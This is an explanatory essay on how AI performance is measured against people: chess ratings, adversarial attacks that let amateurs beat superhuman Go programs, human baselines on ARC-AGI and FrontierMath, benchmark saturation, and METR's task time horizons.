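Alexander considered several ways to reconcile the claims, one being that brains did not evolve to play chess. He imagined a child whose parents had locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only ran Minecraft. To get a calculator, she had to build one out of the game's blocks, and it was very slow. Similarly, bad chess players may be using very little of what their brains can do, so a program that beats them is still nowhere near matching a human mind. Alexander doubted that this was the whole explanation, because self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst and the best drivers, and people's brains are well suited to driving. He also took seriously the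 possibility that Yudkowsky was wrong and the human range is wide.

A reader of Grace's post raised another problem, which is that the best chess players are both intelligent and highly trained, so the gap between them and beginners may mostly reflect training. The reader compared this to a language model before and after extra training on British history. The two versions have much the same general ability, but it might take twenty years of AI progress for a model without the extra training to do as well on a history test as the one with it.

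The chess record largely supports this reply. Beginners are rated 800 mainly because they lack experience. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the human record of 2882, was rated only about 2000 in his youth, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He gained almost 900 points, more than 40 percent of the distance from beginner to record holder, though his maturing brain may explain some of this. Machines also spent many years at the bottom of the range. In 1984 the leader of the Swedish list had just 1631 points, so programs apparently took 27 of the 49 years to get slightly past an average player. They probably got there sooner, since the leader was a small machine with a 4-megahertz chip and the best research computers were probably stronger.

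It is fairer to compare people who have all trained seriously. Between 1984 and 2006, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 58 points a year. At that rate, programs took about 11 years to get from a professional's 2200 to Kasparov's 2851, which is much less than 49 years but far more than a day. Professionals don't all practise equally well, so even this rating gap must partly reflect training and can't be used to measure the range of general ability. The ImageNet figure is even less useful for this, because it compares untrained people with someone who had practised.

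Slow progress through the range of skill among trained people still matters for narrow tasks. Anyone who noticed when chess programs began beating beginners had decades to prepare for a machine champion, but only about a decade was left once the programs were beating professionals.

### What replaced games against people

Once programs were far ahead, games against people stopped being a good way to compare them. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

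E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here, d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. If d is 0, each side can expect half the points. If d is 800, then 10^(800/400) is 100, and the weaker side can expect 1/101 of the points, or about one win or two draws in 100 games.

The best program on the Swedish rating list was rated 3529 in 2019, and the best one in July 2020 was rated 3558. At his peak, Carlsen could have expected to score about 2.4 points in 100 games against the older program and 2.0 against the newer one. He would have had to play thousands of games to show which was better. If the programs played each other, the newer one should score about 54 points in 100 games, and a few hundred games would probably be enough to detect the difference.

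Programmers therefore rate chess engines, the programs that choose the moves, by playing them against each other. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a match of 100 rounds between two versions of the engine Stockfish, swapping colours each time, and recommends at least 100 games for useful precision. By varying the thinking time, its author estimated that faster hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of recent progress and better algorithms the rest. Hardware therefore doesn't explain most of the recent gains, which weakens one of the differences Grace suggested between game programs and general AI.

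Engine ratings do not require human players, much as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares language models by their results on many tests. But the ratings are only relative, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of their games. The claim that Rybka passed Kasparov in 2006 therefore depends on how well the Swedish list matches the human scale. Ratings also do not show how close an engine is to perfect play, and AI Impacts knew of no upper limit for chess.

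Human Go players can still serve as a measure of stronger programs if they play with a handicap, which lets the weaker side start with extra stones on the board. Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest professionals, recently beat the leading open-source program, KataGo, two games to one with a two-stone handicap. A close match with a handicap shows the size of the gap far better than a long series of defeats without one.

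Perfect play is an absolute measure, but only in solved games. Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved draughts in 2007, proving that either side can force a draw from the starting position. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), this is a "weak" solution, which guarantees the result from the start of the game but doesn't give the best move in every position that might follow a mistake. A player who never loses may still miss chances to beat weaker opponents, so two perfect players can get different results against the same person.

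Schaeffer's earlier program, Chinook, had drawn six games in 1994 with Marion Tinsley, the best human player, before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. Those draws showed only that they were evenly matched. With a solution to the game, researchers can check whether either side made a losing move. Players also began taking their arguments to Schaeffer, and Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Chinook settled one about a position that a journal had published in 1800.

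The University of Alberta's program Cepheus did much the same for limit hold'em poker in 2015, with a strategy that *AI Performance on Human Tasks* calls unbeatable. Nobody has solved chess or full-sized Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) continues a long effort to find exact results for small Go boards. Strong programs can suggest what perfect play looks like on a 9x9 board, but their assessments still change. In the new analysis of that board in *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most of the lines that had looked like draws still did, but the assessments of some other variations changed a lot.

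### When human partners stopped helping

In 1998 Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player has a computer. According to the Internet Chess Club, he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, to show that a person guiding a computer was stronger than either alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament of this kind. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "a weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone".

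By 2024 this was no longer true. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that engines had been too strong for the old human-computer teams "for years". He explained that the human partner had chosen which engine to trust when the engines disagreed, and had usually added little chess judgment. That skill became useful again as engines grew more diverse, but a program now makes the choice.

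So human partners stopped helping sometime between 2005 and 2024, probably well before 2024. Finding a more exact date would require a series of matches between the best human-engine teams and the best engines at the same time limits. The date would also depend on those limits, since people contribute more when they have days to study a position rather than minutes.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a much broader claim by the writer Gwern, that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years in any field. Another reader objected that a game with fixed options and no hidden information is a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either. Gwern's reply is fair to Cowen and Kasparov but doesn't support a ten-year limit elsewhere. A chess position gives a human partner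 nothing to contribute except a better move or a better choice of engine, while a lawyer working with an AI may know things about the client that nobody has written down.

Machines have also changed how well people play on their own. Bilalić and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argued that AI had improved human play. Wilkenfeld, writing in The New Atlantis, describes how engines refuted many openings that had seemed playable. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without engines to learn from. The best human player is therefore a changing reference point, even when playing without a computer, though a gain of a few rating points matters little when the machine is hundreds ahead.

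People still compare themselves with one another. Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* reported that several phone apps could outclass top grandmasters. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess has nevertheless become more popular. Human ratings still predict who will win a human tournament.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A program's rating reflects how well it does on average against its usual opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied the worst case by looking for the opponent best able to exploit a program's weaknesses. They trained a second program, the adversary, over thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see or alter the network itself. In actual games, it could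 only play ordinary moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by preventing KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. They then trained another adversary with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against the unmodified KataGo running at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. KataGo is already much stronger than any person at that setting. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

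The adversary did not play well, and human amateurs could beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

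KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to neighbouring stone. Around a closed ring, the totals would keep circulating and the network would count the same liberties several times. In many test positions, breaking the ring made the error disappear. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the general idea. He estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would rarely correct the mistake.

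Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anybody. Other people have since used the trick against several leading programs.

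KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating for each player can describe these results. The adversary also won 3.5 percent of its games against another program, ELF OpenGo, without having trained against it. One of the researchers calculated that a person who won that often against the world's top human player would have a rating in the top 250. Yet that researcher, a weak amateur, had beaten the adversary. Grace's estimate for AlphaGo also assumed that results carry over between opponents. That assumption seems safer in her case, since both versions of AlphaGo were built to play good Go.

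From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won almost none of its games, but after further training it won 47 percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two new defences. One defence trained a program over nine rounds. In each round, the program learned to resist an adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

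| Program | Defence | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program derived from KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attacks used rings. The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation based on KataGo's type of network, but his point about rare positions could still hold. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) had more success with a network that combines both types. This network lost to the adversary less often, but it still lost some games.

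The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 percent to 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, trained against the nine-round program, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against a fixed attack takes little computing power. However, the next attacker can train against the protected program. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

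Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Almost all of them learn by playing against themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this leaves them unprepared for odd strategies. They suggest training against more varied opponents, but didn't test this. Still, the experiments show that a program can be far better than people on average and make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

Some readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought the title went too far, because a computer had found the trick using a lot of computation and people only carried it out. Its author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and their wins still count. KataGo is superhuman against people playing ordinary Go, but it can lose badly to a good amateur who knows about its weakness with rings, so either description is defensible if the measure is stated. A student who uses KataGo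 to review games will rarely see this weakness, but if someone offered a prize for beating it, a player would probably exploit the weakness to win.

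## Human scores on AI test sets

Developers test most AI systems on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, and report the percentage of answers that match an answer key. Someone still has to choose which people's score to compare with the system's, and that choice often determines whether the system is considered superhuman.

The early human scores did not come from specialists. On ImageNet, the human score that a program passed in 2015 came from one practised annotator. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018, used crowdworkers with brief training. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured their average score at 87.1, and a language model had passed it by July of that year. Specialists might have scored higher, such as a dog breeder on ImageNet's many dog breeds or an editor on GLUE.

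### Average people and panels on ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, and Chollet meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI.

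How easy the ARC puzzles are depends on who tries them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every puzzle. Crowdworkers found the public puzzles harder, averaging 64 percent on the evaluation set according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But *H-ARC* (2024), the study that recruited them, found that 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so workers given each. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Both scores were higher than the crowdworkers' average and lower than those of the two people who tried the private puzzles, though they didn't all face the same puzzles.

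Pooling raises machine scores too. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the private puzzles, while 49 percent were solved by at least one entry. Comparing a group of people with a single AI system therefore gives the people an advantage that comes from pooling, not from being human.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came with a much larger human study. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, in 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115 to $150, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Participants succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. A puzzle remained eligible only if at least two people each solved at least part of it within two tries. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60 percent, but the official leaderboard lists a "human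 panel" at 100 percent.

Both figures can be right. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each of them has a 60 percent chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is then

1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.996

so a group of quite ordinary solvers would clear the bar on almost every puzzle. Removing the puzzles that fewer than two people solved takes the panel's score to exactly 100 percent, which makes that score a result of how the researchers built the test. The LessWrong post points out that some very hard puzzles will also have got in by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, a group of nine would still include at least two solvers about 26 percent of the time.

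The leaderboard lists human scores of 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but the first is one person's score and the second is the panel's. A reader comparing them could conclude that the newer puzzles are slightly easier for people. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, said when it launched ARC-AGI-2 that the new puzzles kept "the same relative ease for humans". But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

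The table compares two AI systems with three human references. The lowest human reference is the LessWrong post's estimate, based on a chart showing that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle in the leaderboard's own set solved it.

| Human reference on ARC-AGI-2 | Human score | GPT-5.2 (52.9%) | Claude Opus 5 (90.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the leaderboard's puzzles, estimated | 48–53% | about level or above | above |
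| Average test-taker | 60% | below | above |
| Panel | 100% | below | below |

Writers disagree about whether systems performing at about this level have matched humans. The LessWrong post announced that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the human baseline. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) write that the best verified commercial systems were still far below it at the end of 2025. They may have meant slightly weaker systems, but the choice of baseline also matters, because a score in the low fifties is about level with the lowest of these averages and only half the panel's score.

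The average probably understates what people can do when they try hard. Chollet and colleagues counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. According to the LessWrong post, people who are paid per solution and have a fixed 90 minutes earn the most by skipping the hard puzzles. Another possibility raised in the post is that some puzzles might have several equally valid answers, which would lower anyone's score. That now looks unlikely for most of the puzzles, because AI systems have since scored above 90 percent.

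None of these figures can show that a system is superhuman in the sense of beating the best person. Participants attempted only about 33 test grids each, and the LessWrong post reports no known case of anyone solving all 120 puzzles in the leaderboard's set. A talented person with a free weekend might score 95 or 100 percent, and testing a few dozen such people would be cheap compared with developing an AI model.

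### Teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The original 300 problems come in three tiers, running roughly from undergraduate to research level. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. It split them into eight teams of four or five and gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

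Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19 percent of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, one of the two best models at the time, solved 22 percent. Between them, the teams solved 35 percent of the problems, including every problem that the model solved.

The model solved five problems, more than the average team, which solved between four and five, but fewer than the eight solved by all the teams together. The teams' scores generally ranged from 13 to 26 percent, so the strongest team did slightly better than the model. Epoch AI tested only teams, so it is unclear how the model compared with any single mathematician.

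The average score understates what a well-staffed team could do, because no team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields. The pooled score is too high, because it gives people up to eight chances at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for the competition lies between the two, at about 20 to 30 percent. It also chose problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning and thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full set if knowledge counted too.

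Epoch AI then tried to estimate a human score for all 300 problems. Research-level problems made up 70 percent of the competition but 40 percent of the full set. Weighting the results by tier raised the average team's score to about 30 percent and the teams' pooled score to 52 percent. The same weighting gave o4-mini-medium about 37 percent, although it had scored 19 percent on the full set. If weighting inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the corrected scores would be about 15 and 27 percent. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to people, so Epoch AI's preferred range of 30 to 50 percent is a rough guess.

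The comparison also depends on how much time the teams had. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. The teams might have solved many more problems in a week. The competition is a fair comparison for somebody who needs an answer the same day, but a poor guide to what mathematicians can eventually solve.

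Epoch AI later added a fourth tier of research-level problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that o4-mini led on this tier in July 2025 with 6.3 percent, and most leading models scored zero. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the MIT teams attempted none of these problems, so the teams' results can't show how people compare with AI on them.

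### Common faults in human baselines

*Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the human scores that AI researchers use. According to a summary by Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, it found that samples were small or recruited for convenience, that people and models answered different sets of questions, and that researchers didn't report how uncertain their results were.

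Two people supplied the human score for ARC-AGI-1, and Epoch AI's human results for FrontierMath cover 23 problems from a set of 300. A model that solves five of those 23 scores 22 percent, compared with 19 percent for the average human team. If the 23 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 42 percent, a range that includes the scores of the average team and the best team, as well as the teams' combined score.

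The conditions of a test can matter more than the size of the sample. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an AI system got between 80 and 85.5 percent right and 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers, some with ties to Microsoft, didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. A patient with a baffling illness would normally want a specialist who could do both. The result supports the claim that the system diagnoses such cases better than unaided generalists, but not that it diagnoses better than doctors in ordinary practice.

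Better reporting would let readers see such limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also describe any differences between the human and AI versions, or explain why they give no human score. Chollet and colleagues report much of this for ARC-AGI-2, but the LessWrong post complains that they say little about how they found their 407 participants.

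### When a test saturates

A test saturates when systems score so near its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The practical maximum can be below 100 percent because answer keys can contain errors. Margondai and colleagues cite research that found errors in the answers to 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects. A flawless test-taker would score about 93.5 percent, so much of the difference between models that score above 90 percent may come from whether they make the same mistakes as the answer key.

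A test can also saturate for people. Chollet and colleagues note that people at the higher end of the ability range could solve over 97 percent of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort. The test therefore couldn't separate a clever person from a brilliant one, and a machine that scored 98 percent could have matched either.

Human scores on specialist tests have not stayed ahead of AI for long either. When researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The best model scored 39 percent. According to Margondai and colleagues, models passed the experts within about a year. They estimate that AI usually takes one to two years to go from well below expert level to at or above it, though this covers only the tests on which AI did catch up.

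Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in the same way. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent, but four teams passed 85 percent in 2026. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports a score of 91.25 percent with open-source AI and no internet access. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls the test "effectively saturated".

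By then ARC Prize had released a third version, made up of small computer games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game on their only attempt, and that ARC Prize revised or removed games that were too difficult. Again, the claim that people can solve the whole test reflects how ARC Prize put it together.

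This time, the human reference is one strong player. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, judged by the number of moves. An AI's score on each level of a game is

(human moves / AI moves)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human needed 10 moves and the AI took 100, it scores 1 percent for that level. Most people would also lose points, since a player who needed half as many moves again as the second-best would score only 44 percent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90 percent. Under this formula, that would require them to use at most about 5 percent more moves than the second-best of ten on a typical level, which seems unlikely for beginners. His figure may refer to the share of games that people finish.

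The best models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent by July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent by early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that in December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent in the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the same set-up, but 100 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

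The standard set-up is better for ranking models, but the one with extra software may be a fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With that software, one system has already matched the second-best of ten beginners throughout. Its score can't rise any further, even if it later needs half as many moves as any person.

The people tested were beginners who had never seen the games, whereas Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. If practice explains part of its ARC-AGI-3 score, the fair comparison would be with people who had spent a few weeks on similar games, and ARC Prize did not test any such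 people.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. It will have to test another group of people and decide again whose scores to use as the baseline.

### Norms for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want a human reference that survives when one test replaces another. Their scale gives each question a level, instead of giving a whole test one human score:

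L = −log_B(p)

Here p is again the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and the base B sets the size of a step. A system's level could then carry over from an old test to a new one, as long as researchers had placed both tests' questions on the scale.

With B at 10 and about 8.2 billion people alive, simple arithmetic puts the top of the scale at

L = log₁₀(8,200,000,000) ≈ 9.9

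A problem that nobody can solve has no level, because p is zero. The limit also depends on the base. With the bases that Romero and colleagues fitted to human data, a question that only one person in the world could answer would be at about level 8 for attention, 14 for knowledge and 49 for verbal comprehension. Readers of an AI system's profile would need to know these limits to tell how close the system was to the best human in each ability.

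In practice, human data stop at a much lower level. The largest groups in the data are the hundreds of thousands of pupils who took part in international school studies. Even a random sample of 450,000 people worldwide would be expected to include only four or five who could answer a level-5 question on the base-10 scale. Anything above that level has to be extrapolated.

Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate what share of everyone alive would answer a test question correctly, taking account of age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school. One of their examples is a school mathematics question about walking speed, which 19 percent of 15-year-olds in an international study answered correctly.

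The method's average error on reasoning puzzles, 3 to 4 percentage points, has little effect on the level of an easy question but can greatly change the level of a hard one. If the true share is 50 percent and the model estimates 47, the level moves from 0.30 to 0.33. If the true share is 0.1 percent and the model estimates 3.1, the level falls from 3 to 1.5, and a question that one person in a thousand can answer looks like one that one in 32 can answer. This matters because strong AI systems are interesting mainly for their performance on hard questions. The errors might be smaller for rare skills, but the published averages don't show that.

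The method also seems to need Western-like populations to work, although Romero and colleagues developed it to correct for samples that are mostly Western. On the international school tests, the models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true results for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, there was almost no correlation (about 0.02). Romero and colleagues interpret this pattern as a measure of cultural distance and as evidence that the errors are predictable.

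Researchers could reduce this problem by testing more people in more countries, without relying on language models. Testing a few thousand well-chosen adults would give good estimates for questions that at least one person in a hundred can answer. That would be enough to compare AI with typical people, but not with specialists.

Even a perfect world norm would be an odd standard for many purposes, because it would include babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this could make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a standard based on healthy, educated adults. They reply that the world's population only sets the scale, and that researchers can then mark the level of any group on it, such as nurses or engineers. This answers the objection if researchers test those groups.

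### Comparing models with each other

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does without people altogether. It combines results from many benchmarks by estimating a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every test. The expected score of a model on a test is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the model should get half the marks. The idea is close to the Elo system in chess, with tests in place of opponents.

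Epoch AI fits these numbers together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. When an old test becomes saturated, harder tests replace it, and models that took both keep the scale continuous. The index isn't capped at the level of the best human and doesn't require a new group of human participants.

Epoch AI chose its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and the numbers have no meaning outside the comparison between models. A model with 160 points is ahead of GPT-5 by half the gap between those two models, but the score doesn't show whether it could pass a bar exam or do a week's work for an accountant. Romero and colleagues also object that a population of models is a very volatile reference point because the models change so quickly. Fixing two of them at set values keeps the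 scale from drifting with each new release, but it doesn't make the points easier to interpret.

The same is true of other rankings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. Customers can use that score to choose between models, but governments can learn very little from it about future job losses.

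Alberto's discussion of GPT-5.6 shows what a human reference adds. The model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. A ranking of models would have shown this huge improvement, but not that the score was still far below that of the beginners who set the baseline.

Adding people to the Capabilities Index as if they were another model would not solve the problem, because their position would depend on which test was used. In spring 2025, o4-mini-medium scored slightly higher than the average team of gifted mathematicians on FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-2, the same model scored 2.4 percent, while people recruited from the general public averaged 60 percent. People would therefore rank just below o4-mini-medium if placed by their FrontierMath results, but far above it if placed by their ARC-AGI-2 results.

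## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures them in hours of human work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Human time is only the unit, and no number of hours counts as human level, so a model's score can keep rising from minutes to hours to days. Anyone who has hired a programmer has some idea of what each increase is worth.

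The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

### From timed programmers to a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times,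 which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70.

METR then runs the AI model six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

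The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50 percent the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is the time t at which log₂(t) = α/β. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80 percent horizon is the time t at which log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β.

Suppose an invented model attempts three tasks of each of four lengths, with six runs per task.

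| Human time | Successes in 18 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 1 to 8 |

The model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. They are even at 2 hours, the model's 50 percent horizon, and 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, its 80 percent horizon. The same curve puts the 99 percent horizon at about 73 seconds, but no task in the example is that short, so this figure is only a guess from the curve's shape. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

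The 50 percent in a 50 percent horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only a task's length can't tell which group it belongs to.

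### Four minutes to sixteen hours

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. Most of the figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
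| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's data file, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At face value, the horizon quadrupled in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, doubling every three months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the doubling time was about eight months, and if it is 66 hours, about six weeks. The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 alone are therefore not precise enough to tell whether progress sped up.

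Small choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which probably explains why the estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours.

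The trend over several years is much more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If METR had hired programmers who were all twice as fast, for instance, every horizon would be half as long but would still double just as often. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

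### When the tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. If the invented model had succeeded in all 72 runs, its curve would never fall to 50 percent, and the data would set no upper limit on its horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or longer. According to Lee, the hardest take about 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

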